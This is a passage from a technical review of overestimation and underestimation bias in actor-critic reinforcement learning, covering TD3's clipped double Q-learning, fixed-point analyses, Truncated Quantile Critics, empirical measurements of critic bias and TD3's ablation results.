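For independent errors this shortfall is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. *Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (He and Hou, 2020) also proves this result. It then considers N critics whose errors are independent and uniform between −δ and δ, and finds that their minimum falls short by δ(N − 1)/(N + 1) on average. This has the same form as Thrun and Schwartz's formula for the maximum over actions, with the opposite sign. For two critics the shortfall is δ/3 (the paper prints δ/2, which does not follow from its formula). That is 0.58 standard deviations of the uniform distribution, close to the 0.56 above, so the shape of the error distribution makes little difference between these two cases.

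Correlation matters a great deal. The shortfall disappears when the critics always err together, and so does the protection against overestimation.

### A persistent bias of one becomes 99

A bias from the minimum builds up from state to state just as maximisation bias does. If the minimum adds a bias b at each step, the resulting constant error e in the critics satisfies e = γ(e + b), which gives

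e = γb / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, e is 99 times b. The table applies this to the shortfall of the minimum, with σ = 1:

| Correlation of the critics' errors | Shortfall at each step | Accumulated shortfall at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 6 |

The last column is for a task that never ends, with the same σ in every state. If only 100 steps of future value remain, the factor is 63 instead of 99.

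The minimum lowers the estimate of the action that the target actor outputs. By the formula above, this lowered estimate enters the target and spreads to earlier states just as an inflated one would. This limits a common defence of the minimum. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation because the actor avoids underestimated actions, so the values of those actions do not spread through the policy update. Their argument holds when the critic happens to rate an action too low and the target actor outputs another one instead, but it does not hold for the action that the target actor outputs. He and Hou repeat the defence and state that the error does not propagate when the critic updates, which contradicts the formula.

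### Biases that both critics share

The shortfall formula assumed unbiased critics. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2021) reject that assumption in *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if the critics' errors averaged zero, there would be no bias to explain, and that critics sharing a replay buffer cannot have independent errors. Their objection holds for the actions the actor outputs. Over all actions the errors may well average zero, but the actor favors actions whose values the critic overestimates, which creates the bias.

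Saglam and colleagues therefore give both critics the same positive bias μ at the target action. The expected error of the minimum becomes

μ − σ√((1 − ρ)/π),

and the target is too low only if σ exceeds μ√(π/(1 − ρ)). With independent errors, σ must be at least 1.8 times the shared bias. At a correlation of 0.9 it must be 5.6 times as large. Below that threshold, TD3 still overestimates.

They also argue that underestimation grows when rewards vary widely, because varied rewards raise σ. The formula supports this only if the variation makes the critics disagree. TD3 trains both critics on the same batch and target, so an unusually high reward raises both estimates together. This increases σ, which enlarges the shortfall, but also ρ, which reduces it.

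### Selection and clipping together

The shared bias μ is a simplification. The two critics are unlikely to be equally biased, because the actor is trained to maximize only Q₁. Their biases can be calculated exactly in the example of equally good actions. Suppose n actions have the same true value, every error is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and the actor has found the action that Q₁ rates highest.

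Q₁'s error at that action is the largest of n draws; call it M_n. Q₂'s error there is an ordinary draw, Z, because Q₂ played no part in the choice. The minimum and the maximum of two numbers add up to their sum, so

E[min(M_n, Z)] = E[M_n] + E[Z] − E[max(M_n, Z)] = E[M_n] − E[M_{n+1}].

The last step holds because the larger of M_n and Z is the largest of n + 1 independent draws. With two actions, the result is 0.564 − 0.846, or about −0.28. With ten, it is 1.539 − 1.586, or about −0.05. The result is always negative because an extra draw raises the expected maximum.

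The underestimation is smaller with ten actions than with two. When Q₁ selects among many actions, its error at the selected one is usually large and positive, so the minimum is nearly always Q₂'s estimate, which is unbiased. The minimum discards Q₂'s estimate only occasionally, when Q₂'s error is the larger of the two.

Shared errors change the picture. Let each critic's error at an action be the sum of a part common to both critics and a part of its own, each contributing half the variance, so that ρ = 0.5. When Q₁ picks its favourite action it now also picks a high common part, and on average Q₂'s error there is half of Q₁'s. The figures for shared errors in the table treat M_n as normally distributed with its correct mean and variance:

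| Actions and errors | Q₁'s estimate alone | Q₂'s estimate of Q₁'s choice | The lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 actions, independent | +0.56 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 10 actions, independent | +1.54 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 actions, half shared | +0.56 | +0.28 | +0.02 |
| 10 actions, half shared | +1.54 | +0.77 | +0.67 |

If the same bias arose in every state, the critics in the ten-action case with half the error variance shared would overestimate by 66 at γ = 0.99, compared with 152 for a single critic. Clipping would therefore remove more than half of the overestimation. When there are many actions to choose from, even a little sharing can cause overestimation. With ten actions, sharing about 4% of the error variance is enough to turn the expected underestimate into an overestimate.

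Jiang, Xie and Yang (2021), in *Action Candidate Based Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks*, consider a finite set of actions that are not equally good, with values estimated from independent halves of the data. Double Q-learning chooses an action with one half and estimates its value with the other. On average, the result is no higher than the true maximum, and clipping can only lower it further. They also proved that the underestimation shrinks steadily as the choice is narrowed to the few actions rated highest by the half used for evaluation. Narrowing the choice this way brings back some of the dependence between choosing and evaluating that Double Q-learning removed. These results require the two halves to be independent, and TD3's critics are not.

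The order of the two operations also matters. TD3's actor climbs Q₁ and the minimum comes afterwards. The method in *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the minimum over N critics for every action first, and then chooses the action with the highest minimum. SAC's actor does much the same when it climbs the minimum of its critics. If errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε and all n actions are equally good, integrating over the errors gives an expected bias of

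ε(1 − 2t), where t is the product of i/(i + 1/N) for i = 1 to n.

Two critics with the same error distribution can produce a clear overestimate or a slight underestimate, depending on whether the actor maximizes their minimum or only one of them. For ten actions and uniform errors, maximizing the minimum gives a bias of +0.82ε with one critic, +0.46ε with two, +0.19ε with three and almost zero with four. TD3 instead maximizes one of its two critics and then takes the minimum of both, which gives a bias of −0.015ε.

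All of these figures assume that the actor finds the best-rated action among a known number of actions with independent errors. A real actor searches locally over a continuous range, where neighbouring actions have similar errors. The example can show whether each factor raises or lowers the bias, but it cannot be used to predict the bias of a trained agent.

### Why the bias disappears in a lookup table

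Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that clipped double Q-learning converges to the optimal values when the critics are lookup tables that store one value for each state-action pair. The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, a discount below 1, rewards with finite variance, and infinitely many visits to every pair. The learning rate α must fall slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite.

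The key step concerns the gap between the two tables, Q_A and Q_B. Both move towards the same target y:

Q_A ← Q_A + α(y − Q_A)
Q_B ← Q_B + α(y − Q_B)

Subtracting one line from the other cancels y, whatever its value, and leaves

(Q_B − Q_A) ← (1 − α)(Q_B − Q_A).

Each visit therefore multiplies the gap by 1 − α. If α is fixed at 0.1, for example, 22 visits reduce a gap of 5 to about 0.5. The clipped target differs from the ordinary Q-learning target only where Q_B is lower than Q_A, and the difference is γ times the gap. As the gap vanishes, the algorithm approaches ordinary Q-learning, which converges under the same conditions.

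The theorem thus rules out a lasting underestimate in this setting, but it does not establish an advantage over Q-learning. Q-learning also converges, though it can take a very long time, as van Hasselt's roulette experiment showed. Once the two tables agree, taking the minimum has no effect, so it cannot counter maximisation bias caused by random rewards. Fujimoto and colleagues note that Double Q-learning usually handles this randomness by updating one randomly chosen table at a time. They update both because they are concerned with function approximation error.

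The cancellation fails for neural networks. A gradient step on one batch also changes the estimates for states and actions outside the batch, and the changes differ between two networks with different weights. New disagreements can appear as fast as training removes old ones. The bias from taking the minimum therefore persists only if approximation error persists.

### Getting stuck on a wrong estimate

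The accumulation formula applies to a constant bias and a fixed policy. In *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied the case where the errors also affect which action the program chooses. In their model, each iteration computes exact targets and then adds fresh random errors to the two estimates. They looked for *approximate fixed points*, values that an iteration leaves unchanged on average.

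Their main example has two states and no randomness apart from the errors, which are uniform between −1 and 1. In state s₀, the program can stay, for a reward of 1.1, or move to state s₁, for a reward of 1. It can never leave s₁, where every step earns 1. With γ = 0.99, s₁ is worth 100 and staying in s₀ forever is worth 110, so staying is best.

Double Q-learning has three fixed points in this problem:

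| Estimated value of s₀ | How often the program chooses to stay |
|---|---|
| 100.16 | 62.2% |
| 101.16 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

The lowest value, 100.16, reproduces itself on average. If the program estimates s₀ at 100.16, then staying is worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and moving is worth 100. The difference of 0.26 is small compared with errors of up to 1, so the first critic picks the wrong action 38% of the time. The second critic values both actions correctly on average, so the new estimate averages 0.622 × 100.26 + 0.378 × 100 = 100.16. At 110 the difference between the actions is 10, which is too large for the errors to reverse. The average iteration moves estimates slightly below 101.16 down towards 100.16 and estimates slightly above it up towards 110.

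Random errors can carry the program over the tipping point, but this may take a long time. Ren and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from a starting value of 100, using normally distributed errors and a learning rate of 0.01. After 200,000 iterations, nearly a third had not reached the optimal value. They compare the low fixed points to saddle points in optimisation, where progress stalls but is not strictly blocked.

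They also proved that every fixed point of double Q-learning in this model equals the true value of some random policy, such as the one that stays 62.2% of the time. The estimate at a fixed point therefore never exceeds the optimal value. This proof again requires independent errors.

Clipped double Q-learning can also have several fixed points. Ren and colleagues found three, at 100.49, 101.83 and 101.92, in a slightly modified version of the example. At the lowest, the program chooses the better action 83.1% of the time, and at the other two it almost always does. Ordinary Q-learning does not meet the condition they used to construct these examples, but they leave open whether it can have several fixed points for another reason.

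### A bias acts like a changed reward

Ren and colleagues also proved that any approximate fixed point is exactly the optimal value function of a modified problem. This problem has the same states, actions and transitions, but the reward for every action in a state also includes the bias that one iteration adds in that state at the fixed point. Overestimation therefore acts as a bonus for passing through a state, and underestimation acts as a penalty, which helps to explain when a bias does harm.

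If taking the minimum lowers the estimated future value by the same amount in every state and the task never ends, the ranking of policies does not change. The ranking can change if episodes can end, because a target at a final step contains no future value to lower. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 at each step for as long as it stays upright, which is worth 100, and the minimum lowers the estimate by 0.56 at each future state. The critics then estimate the value of staying upright at about 44. An action that ended the episode with a single reward of 60 would have a higher estimated value, although its true value is 40 lower.

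The minimum can also lower the estimates for some states more than others. Suppose it is applied to the two-state example with the errors unchanged. In s₁ there are two equally good actions, and by the selection formula the minimum lowers the estimate by 1/6 per step. In s₀, a program that always stays has no close alternative to choose from, and the minimum lowers the estimate by the full 1/3 per step. The estimated value of s₁ falls from 100 to 83.3, and that of staying in s₀ forever falls from 110 to 76.7. Staying earns 0.1 more per step, but its estimate is lowered by about 0.17 more per step, so it no longer looks better. At the only fixed point, the estimated value of s₀ is about 83.5 and the program stays only 61% of the time.

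A large bias in value estimates can also have little effect on the quality of the policy. Ren and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and five actions each, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. After 50,000 iterations, Q-learning overestimated values by 33.15 on average and double Q-learning underestimated them by 16.36. Their policies were almost equally good, falling short of the optimal value by 0.73 and 0.68 respectively. In these problems every state connects to many others, so many policies are close to optimal and misranking them loses little value. Ren and colleagues expect accurate values to matter more in tasks with branches, where one choice closes off others.

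Whether overestimation or underestimation is worse also depends on the task. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning for Continous Control Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares agents in two versions of a small simulated environment with noisy rewards, which differ only in their mean reward μ. Agents that underestimate do better when μ is −1, and agents that overestimate do better when μ is +1. Overestimation leads an agent into noisy regions, which helps only if those regions are good.

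Some evidence suggests that underestimation also holds back larger systems. Ren and colleagues computed a second value estimate by working backwards through a table of transitions recorded from agents playing Atari games, and used it as a floor under the training target. The floor improved both Double DQN and its clipped version in most games. Clipping alone hardly improved on Double DQN and helped mainly in combination with the floor. In the game Zaxxon, Double DQN often settled on a policy that failed to steer an aircraft through a gap in a wall, while the agent with the floor quickly learned to do so. Ren and colleagues offer this as a possible case of a low fixed point. But the floor also makes the targets less variable and passes rare successes back through the table faster, so the gains cannot be credited to reduced underestimation alone.

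## Critic predictions compared with true values

The proofs do not establish whether a trained TD3 agent overestimates or underestimates values. Researchers therefore test this on particular tasks by running the trained actor in simulation, recording the reward it collects, and comparing that reward with the critic's prediction.

### Measuring the bias of a trained critic

The average discounted return over many simulated episodes, known as a *Monte Carlo* estimate, approximates the true value of a policy. Fujimoto and colleagues tracked bias over training runs of one million time steps by comparing two averages:

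- the critic's value estimates, averaged over 10,000 states;
- the discounted returns of 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy, starting from states sampled from the replay buffer.

The bias is the critic's average value estimate minus the average return. An episode in these tasks can last 1,000 steps, so averaging over 1,000 episodes for a single point on the curve can take a million simulated steps, as many as the whole training run.

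Fujimoto and colleagues compared critic predictions with true values on Hopper and on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. DDPG's critic clearly overestimated on both. The actor-critic version of Double DQN overestimated about as much, and double Q-learning with two actors and two critics overestimated less, though still noticeably. Clipped double Q-learning greatly reduced the gap. These results come from TD3's inventors, who published them as curves with no table of the gaps and covered only two of the seven tasks on which they tested the algorithm.

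Even a perfect critic's predictions can differ from measured returns. A perfect TD3 critic usually looks slightly pessimistic when the test episodes have no smoothing noise. Time limits can make a critic look optimistic instead. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and could walk forever, so its true value is 100 at γ = 0.99. If the simulation stops after 100 more steps, the measured return is only 63, and an exact critic appears to overestimate by 37. Running the simulation for 1,000 steps from each starting state removes almost all of this error.

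The measured bias may also depend on the choice of starting states. The replay buffer holds states that earlier versions of the actor visited, including those from the purely exploratory phase at the start of training. Bias at these states affects training because the targets are computed from them, but it may differ from the bias at the states the current actor visits.

### Truncated Quantile Critics

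A robot simulator gives only sampled returns, and only for the actions that are tried. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) describes a much smaller problem in which the true value of every action can be calculated. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues used it to test Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC), their alternative to taking the minimum of the critics' predictions.

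They objected that taking the minimum over critics allows only coarse control, because the number of critics must be a whole number, and that it discards every estimate except the lowest.

A TQC critic outputs 25 numbers, called *atoms*, that describe the distribution of possible returns instead of giving a single estimate. About 2% of returns should fall below the lowest atom, 6% below the next, and so on up to 98%. The average of the atoms is the ordinary value estimate. Training uses *quantile regression*, which penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally. For the top atom, the penalty is 49 times as large when the target is above it as when the target is equally far below it, which pushes the atom towards the upper end of the distribution.

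The standard version builds on SAC and has five critics. To build a training target, it

1. draws the next action from the current policy and collects the 25 atoms of each target critic, 125 in all;
2. sorts the 125 atoms and drops the largest, usually two per critic, or 10 in all;
3. multiplies each remaining atom by γ and adds the reward and SAC's entropy bonus;
4. trains every critic towards the resulting distribution.

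In an invented example, two critics output five atoms each. Critic 1 outputs 46, 50, 54, 60 and 70, which average 56. Critic 2 outputs 45, 48, 51, 54 and 57, which average 51. Dropping the two largest atoms from the pool removes 60 and 70, both from critic 1, and the remaining eight average 50.6. The average of all ten is 53.5, and the smaller of the two critics' averages is 51.

As in TD3, the pessimism affects only the training target. The actor maximizes the average of all the atoms, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets and a second truncation would lower the estimates again.

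TQC's truncation lowers the estimate whenever returns vary, even if all the critics are exactly right, whereas taking the minimum has no effect when the critics agree. If returns were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, dropping the highest two of 25 atoms would lower the estimate by about 1.6. Kuznetsov and colleagues regard this sensitivity to variance as an advantage, since highly variable returns also tend to increase overestimation. The drawback is that TQC also penalises actions whose outcomes are truly random.

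### A problem with a computable Q-function

The test problem has one state, to which every action returns, and an action a between −1 and 1. The reward is a wave-shaped function f(a) plus random noise with standard deviation 0.25, and γ is 0.99. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe three local maxima, near a = −0.94, at the best action near a = 0.31, and at the right-hand end. (Their printed formula, (0.6 + 0.3a) cos 5a, peaks near 0.02 instead. Replacing the cosine with a sine gives the maxima they describe, and the figures below use the sine.)

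Because every action leads back to the same state, the true value of an action under a policy that always plays a_π is

Q^π(a) = f(a) + 99 f(a_π).

The training data were 50 evenly spaced actions with one noisy reward each. The critics trained on these for 3,000 iterations, with no new data. Kuznetsov and colleagues also left out the actor network. They searched a grid of actions 0.001 apart and took the one with the highest estimate, so that the quality of the critics would not get mixed up with the quality of the actor's optimisation. They compared three ways of limiting overestimation:

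| Method | Value in the training target | What the policy maximises | Setting they varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | average of N critics | the same average | N from 3 to 50 |
| MIN | lowest of N critics | the same minimum | N from 2 to 10 |
| TQC | pooled atoms after dropping the largest | average of all atoms | 0 to 16 atoms dropped per critic, out of 25 |

For each setting, they computed the difference between estimated and true value at 2,000 evenly spaced actions, then took the mean (the bias) and variance of these differences. They repeated this with 100 random seeds and averaged the results after discarding the top and bottom 10%. They also recorded the policy error, the distance between the action the policy chose and the best action.

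At its best settings, TQC had the smallest bias and the lowest variance of the three methods. Settings with low bias and variance also tended to lead to actions closer to the best one. Kuznetsov and colleagues published these results as a chart, without a table. They could identify the best setting because they knew the true values, which someone training a real robot would not know.

The structure of the problem helps to explain why bias and policy error went together. Suppose a single critic learns a reward function f̂ that differs slightly from f, and its favourite action is a_π. Once training has converged, its error at any action a is

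[f̂(a) − f(a)] + 99 [f̂(a_π) − f(a_π)].

The second term is the same for every action. If the critic overrates the reward of the action it rates highest by 0.1, it overestimates the value of every action by 9.9, in addition to any error in each action's own reward. The average bias is therefore mostly the critic's error at the action it selected, multiplied by 99. The variance depends only on the first term, which is the only one that can put actions in the wrong order. With the best policy, values are around 70 and differ between actions by at most about 1.6, so an error of 9.9 shared by all actions leaves the choice unchanged, while an error of 0.1 that varies between actions can alter it. In this problem, the large bias results from selecting an overrated action and does not cause the bad choice.

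The test is harsher than TD3's usual conditions because an exhaustive search finds every narrow spurious peak, including some that a gradient-trained actor may miss. The data is also fixed, so no new experience corrects an overrated action. In addition, the MIN policy maximises the minimum of the critics, as SAC's actor does, whereas TD3's actor maximises a single critic.

Kuznetsov and colleagues then trained TQC on five simulated robots and compared it with TD3 and SAC, using ten seeds each. TQC had the highest average return on all five. On Humanoid, a simulated person learning to run, it averaged about 9,540, against 7,760 for SAC and 5,400 for TD3. They chose the number of dropped atoms separately for each robot, and zero worked best on HalfCheetah. They did not compare estimates with true returns on these robots, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from reduced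 bias. Their comparison of components suggests that predicting the whole distribution of returns helps even without truncation.

They recorded which critic each dropped atom came from. With two critics, the one that supplied more of the dropped atoms at a given state and action supplied 65% of them on average, but across the whole buffer each critic supplied about half. The critics therefore overestimate in different places, as clipped double Q-learning assumes. However, the local disagreement looks mild, because assigning each of the four dropped atoms to a critic by coin toss would give the larger supplier about 69%.

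### Underestimation under the minimum

Later studies measured TD3 on more tasks and often found that it underestimated the true values. In *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021), Saglam, Duran and colleagues tested the tuned version of TD3 from its inventors' code. They compared its estimates with the average discounted return of 1,000 randomly initialised episodes, on six tasks over the course of a million steps.

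TD3's critics overestimated the true values at first, then underestimated them for the rest of training. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the gap kept widening as the true values rose. On Humanoid, Swimmer and BipedalWalker, it became roughly constant once the true values stopped rising. Saglam and colleagues show these results only as curves, with no table of the gap's size.

They attribute the widening gap on Ant to more varied rewards. A simpler explanation would also fit their curves, which is that the gap is a constant fraction of the true value. For example, if the critics always estimated 90% of the true value, the gap would grow from 10 to 40 as the true value rose from 100 to 400. Dividing the gap by the true value would help separate the two explanations.

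Saglam and colleagues proposed a rival method, TCD3, which adds a third critic. Its target takes the higher of Q₁ and Q₂, and then the lower of that and Q₃. In some tasks its bias was negligible, and in others it still underestimated by slightly more than half as much as TD3. It matched or exceeded TD3's returns on a wider set of 12 tasks. The case for TCD3 depends on TD3 underestimating, so Saglam and colleagues had a reason to look for tasks where it does. Even so, in both their curves and those of Fujimoto and colleagues, large overestimation did not persist when the target used the minimum of two critics.

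In a more recent measurement, the sign of the critic bias changed with the task. Tran, Canh and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid TD3*, trained a simulated robot arm with a suction gripper on four tasks: reaching an object, picking it up, moving it and putting it down. The policy chose six joint velocities and whether to switch on the suction. Object positions, masses and friction changed at random between episodes. They estimated the bias at every state-action pair the policies visited in test episodes and averaged over four seeds.

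On reaching, the easiest task, plain TD3 and all the variants based on it had negative bias, which Tran and colleagues interpret as underestimation. On the other tasks, the bias of their own method stayed near zero or slightly negative, while two other TD3-based variants overestimated strongly on at least one task. Variants based on SAC, including an adaptation of TQC, had much higher positive bias.

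Tran and colleagues attribute the steady underestimation on the reaching task to its simplicity, which lets the critics converge reliably. But reliable convergence alone would shrink the penalty that comes from taking the minimum of the two critics. More likely, the critics share little overestimation on an easy task, so even a small penalty makes the net error negative. On harder tasks, shared overestimation can cancel or outweigh the penalty.

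Two problems limit what can be concluded from these results. Tran and colleagues define bias as the difference between the Monte Carlo return and the predicted value. If that means return minus prediction, a negative number would indicate overestimation, but they read their plots the opposite way. Their reading fits the rest of the paper, so the definition is probably worded in the wrong order. The comparison also favours their own method, because they used its hyperparameters for every rival and tuned none separately.

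The measured biases also contradict the paper's predicted ranking, in which the TQC variant was among the more pessimistic methods. Tran and colleagues suggest that SAC's random actor adds overestimation that their theorem does not account for.

### Errors that cancel in the average

Average bias can be near zero when large positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose a critic overestimates by 40 at half of the state-action pairs and underestimates by 40 at the rest. Its average bias is zero, but it may rank actions badly. A critic that underestimates by 10 everywhere has an average bias further from zero, but it ranks every action correctly.

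In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured both the mean and the spread of the critic's errors. They ran episodes with the current policy and, for every state and action visited, subtracted the discounted return from the critic's estimate. They divided the mean and standard deviation of these differences by the absolute value of the average return, so that biases early in training, when returns are small, could be compared with later ones. For example, suppose the average return is 200. A critic whose errors average 0 with a standard deviation of 40 would have a scaled mean of 0 and a scaled standard deviation of 0.2. A critic whose estimates are always 10 too low would have a scaled mean of −0.05 and a scaled standard deviation of 0.

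Chen and colleagues compared critic predictions with true values for three SAC-based methods on Ant, each training its critics 20 times per time step instead of once. SAC with the usual minimum of two critics had an average bias that fluctuated during training, and the bias had a high standard deviation. A version that averaged all its critics instead of taking a minimum had a lower standard deviation and learned significantly better. REDQ, the method they proposed, keeps ten critics and takes the minimum of two picked at random for each target. It had a small, nearly constant underestimation and the lowest standard deviation of the three, and it learned fastest.

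Chen and colleagues had a stake in this result, but the comparison between the other two methods is still informative. The method without a minimum learned better than the one with it, and its errors were also more even. Average bias alone would not have predicted this difference in learning.

The number of samples limits how small a bias these measurements can detect. *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (2021) draws 20 state-action pairs from 100 that the policy visited and uses 20 Monte Carlo runs. With 20 independent pairs, the standard error of the average bias is about 22% of the standard deviation across pairs, compared with about 3% for 1,000 pairs. A small average bias measured from 20 pairs could therefore easily have the wrong sign.

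### The critic's error at the actor's own action

The critic might overestimate all actions in a state by the same amount, so even an accurate measurement of overestimation does not show that the actor moved towards the critic's errors.

Low training error does not rule out exploitation, because a critic can fit its stored data almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the actor's action. *MAD-TD* (2024) points out that the buffer may not contain the action the current policy would take in a stored state, even if it covers both the old and the new policy well. The critic's estimate for that action then depends on how the network generalises, which *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) identifies as a source of large errors.

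A direct test of exploitation would compare the critic's error at the actor's action with its error at nearby actions in the same state. For each action, one would reset the simulator to that stored state, take the action, then follow the actor and record the discounted return. If the simulator and actor are deterministic, one run gives the action's true value, and subtracting it from the critic's estimate gives the error.

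Suppose all actions in a state have the same true value, but the critic has a spurious peak of height 10 and width 0.05, with the actor at its centre. The critic's error is 10 at the actor's action and 1.35 at an action 0.1 away, so the actor's action has an excess error of 8.65. If a pessimistic target lowered the whole critic by 12, these errors would become −2 and −10.65. The critic would then underestimate every action, but the excess error would still be 8.65 and the actor would still be on the spurious peak.

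The result depends on which actions are compared. In the earlier example with true value −a² and critic −a² + 0.5a, the actor settles at 0.25, where the error is 0.125. The errors at 0.15 and 0.35 are 0.075 and 0.175, which also average 0.125, so comparing 0.25 with the average of these two neighbours would show no difference in error. Comparing it with 0.15 alone, the neighbour with the higher true value, shows that the critic rates the worse action higher.

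Several studies have plotted critics along the action axis, which covers half of this test. *Zeroth-Order Supervised Policy Improvement* (2020) plots TD3's learned estimates on Pendulum, whose actions have one component, and marks the actor's choice. The estimates did not rise smoothly to a single peak, and in many states the actor did not choose the action with the highest estimate.

*Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* compares ordinary tasks with versions made harder by ignoring actions outside certain regions. In the ordinary inverted pendulum and Hopper tasks, a single actor could follow the plotted critic's slope to its highest point. In the restricted versions, the critic had several separate peaks, and TD3's actor became stuck on a low one.

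The remedy in that work trains extra actors one after another. Each new actor is trained on a copy of the critic in which every value below the best found so far is replaced with that best value, which removes the lower peaks. The agent then takes the proposed action with the highest critic value. This method maximises the critic's value more thoroughly than TD3 does, and it improved returns on the restricted tasks. When the researchers removed the extra actors from a fully trained agent, performance dropped sharply.

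If the higher peaks had been mostly spurious, harder optimisation should have lowered returns instead. Most of the peaks in these tasks were therefore probably real, as one would expect when the permitted actions lie in scattered regions. The plots cannot confirm that the peaks were real because they do not show true values, and the agent kept collecting data that could correct spurious peaks. A rugged critic is therefore weak evidence of exploitation unless one also knows the shape of the true value function.

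SAC adds a further complication because its critic estimates return plus future entropy bonuses. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) trained a second critic without the entropy bonus on the same stored data and plotted both. In one state, a simulated vehicle was about to stray far from its path. The critic with the bonus gave its highest values to actions that took the vehicle further from its path, because the policy was highly random in the states that followed. The critic without the bonus favoured a small, different region of actions. PPO, another algorithm that learned the task, chose an action from that region.

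In this case SAC's peak may be a correct estimate of the quantity it was trained to predict. To measure exploitation in SAC, the true value must include the entropy bonuses, or the peak will look like a critic error. The same work also shows the robot's position in Hopper after each of several actions taken from different parts of the two surfaces. This tests the consequences of particular actions but doesn't measure their long-run return, which the direct test would need.

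## Removing or replacing one part at a time

Measuring a trained critic shows how large its errors are but not what caused them. To find the causes, researchers change one component of the algorithm, retrain, and compare the results.

### Fixed and learning policies on Hopper

Fujimoto and colleagues came closest to switching the actor's optimisation on and off in their target-network experiment on Hopper. They tracked the critic's estimate for a randomly selected state at three target update rates (τ). A target network closes half its distance to a stationary critic in about 69 updates at τ = 0.01 and about 7 at τ = 0.1, while τ = 1 in effect removes the target network. The estimates diverged under fast-updating targets only when the policy was also learning from the critic.

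The comparison between a fixed policy and a learning one is the paper's most direct evidence that the actor's optimisation causes the value estimates to diverge. Both halves of the experiment use the same task and train a critic on its own estimates. If critic error alone were enough, the estimates should also have diverged with the fixed policy at τ = 1, but they only became more volatile. The paper's other evidence compares versions of the algorithm that all have a learning actor.

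A change in the true value cannot explain wildly diverging value estimates. A Hopper agent that scores 3,300 over a full episode of 1,000 steps earns about 3.3 per step, which is worth about 330 at γ = 0.99, so estimates far above 330 must be wrong.

However, a learning policy changes the values that the critic has to estimate, and it also requires estimates for actions that older policies may never have taken. One could separate these effects by training a critic on a recorded sequence of actors from a different run. Those actors would change just as fast, but they would not be trained to maximize this critic's estimates. If the estimates still diverged, a changing policy would be enough to cause the divergence. Fujimoto and colleagues report no such control, and they ran the experiment on one task.

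The divergence also depends on how the agent uses its data. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) varied the target network's update rate τ between 0 and 1 in AVG, an actor-critic method that learns from each experience as it arrives. Target networks did not help, and only large values of τ matched the version without one. A likely reason is that AVG's critic always trains on the current actor's latest action, so it is trained on the real reward for an overrated action as soon as the actor takes it, while TD3 learns mostly from old transitions.

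### TD3's ablation table

Fujimoto and colleagues also trained versions of TD3 with parts missing. They started from a retuned DDPG with none of TD3's three changes. Its actor has a learning rate ten times as high as in the standard DDPG code they used as a reference, and its target networks move five times as fast. It also uses larger batches and simpler exploration noise, and drops a penalty on large critic weights.

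Each figure below is the average undiscounted return over the last ten evaluations in each of ten training runs of a million steps. An evaluation consists of ten episodes without exploration noise, so each figure averages 1,000 episodes.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
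| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG + clipping | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| Retuned DDPG + smoothing | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |
| Retuned DDPG + delay | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |
| Standard DDPG | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |
| Double Q-learning variant | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
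| Double DQN variant | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Removing clipping cuts the return by 80% on Ant and by about 44% on both Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the return rises slightly.

Removing smoothing lowers the return most on Hopper, by 28%, and barely changes it on Ant. Ant has eight motors, and by the earlier calculation, noise flattens a narrow peak far more when there are many motors. If narrow peaks were Ant's main problem, smoothing should have helped there even without clipping. But on Ant, every version without clipping or another form of double estimation returned less than 900, with or without smoothing. So Ant's harmful overestimates probably extend over much of the action range, although nobody plotted its critic to check.

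Removing the delay costs 27% on Hopper and 10% on Ant, and leaves HalfCheetah and Walker2d slightly higher.

#### How the parts interact

The first eight rows, apart from the full version and the retuned DDPG, each have one or two of the three parts, and together the eight cover every possible combination. The effect of a part can therefore be averaged over all four combinations of the other two:

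| Average change in return from adding | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | −56 | +992 | +1,728 | +3,183 |
| Smoothing | +1,623 | +601 | +492 | +57 |
| Delay | +604 | +872 | −90 | +269 |

On Ant and Walker2d, the gains from the three parts are nearly additive. Adding the three separate gains to the retuned DDPG's score gives 4,459 on Ant, where the full algorithm scored 4,185, and 4,676 on Walker2d, where it scored 4,565. On Ant, clipping alone produces about 90% of the full algorithm's gain.

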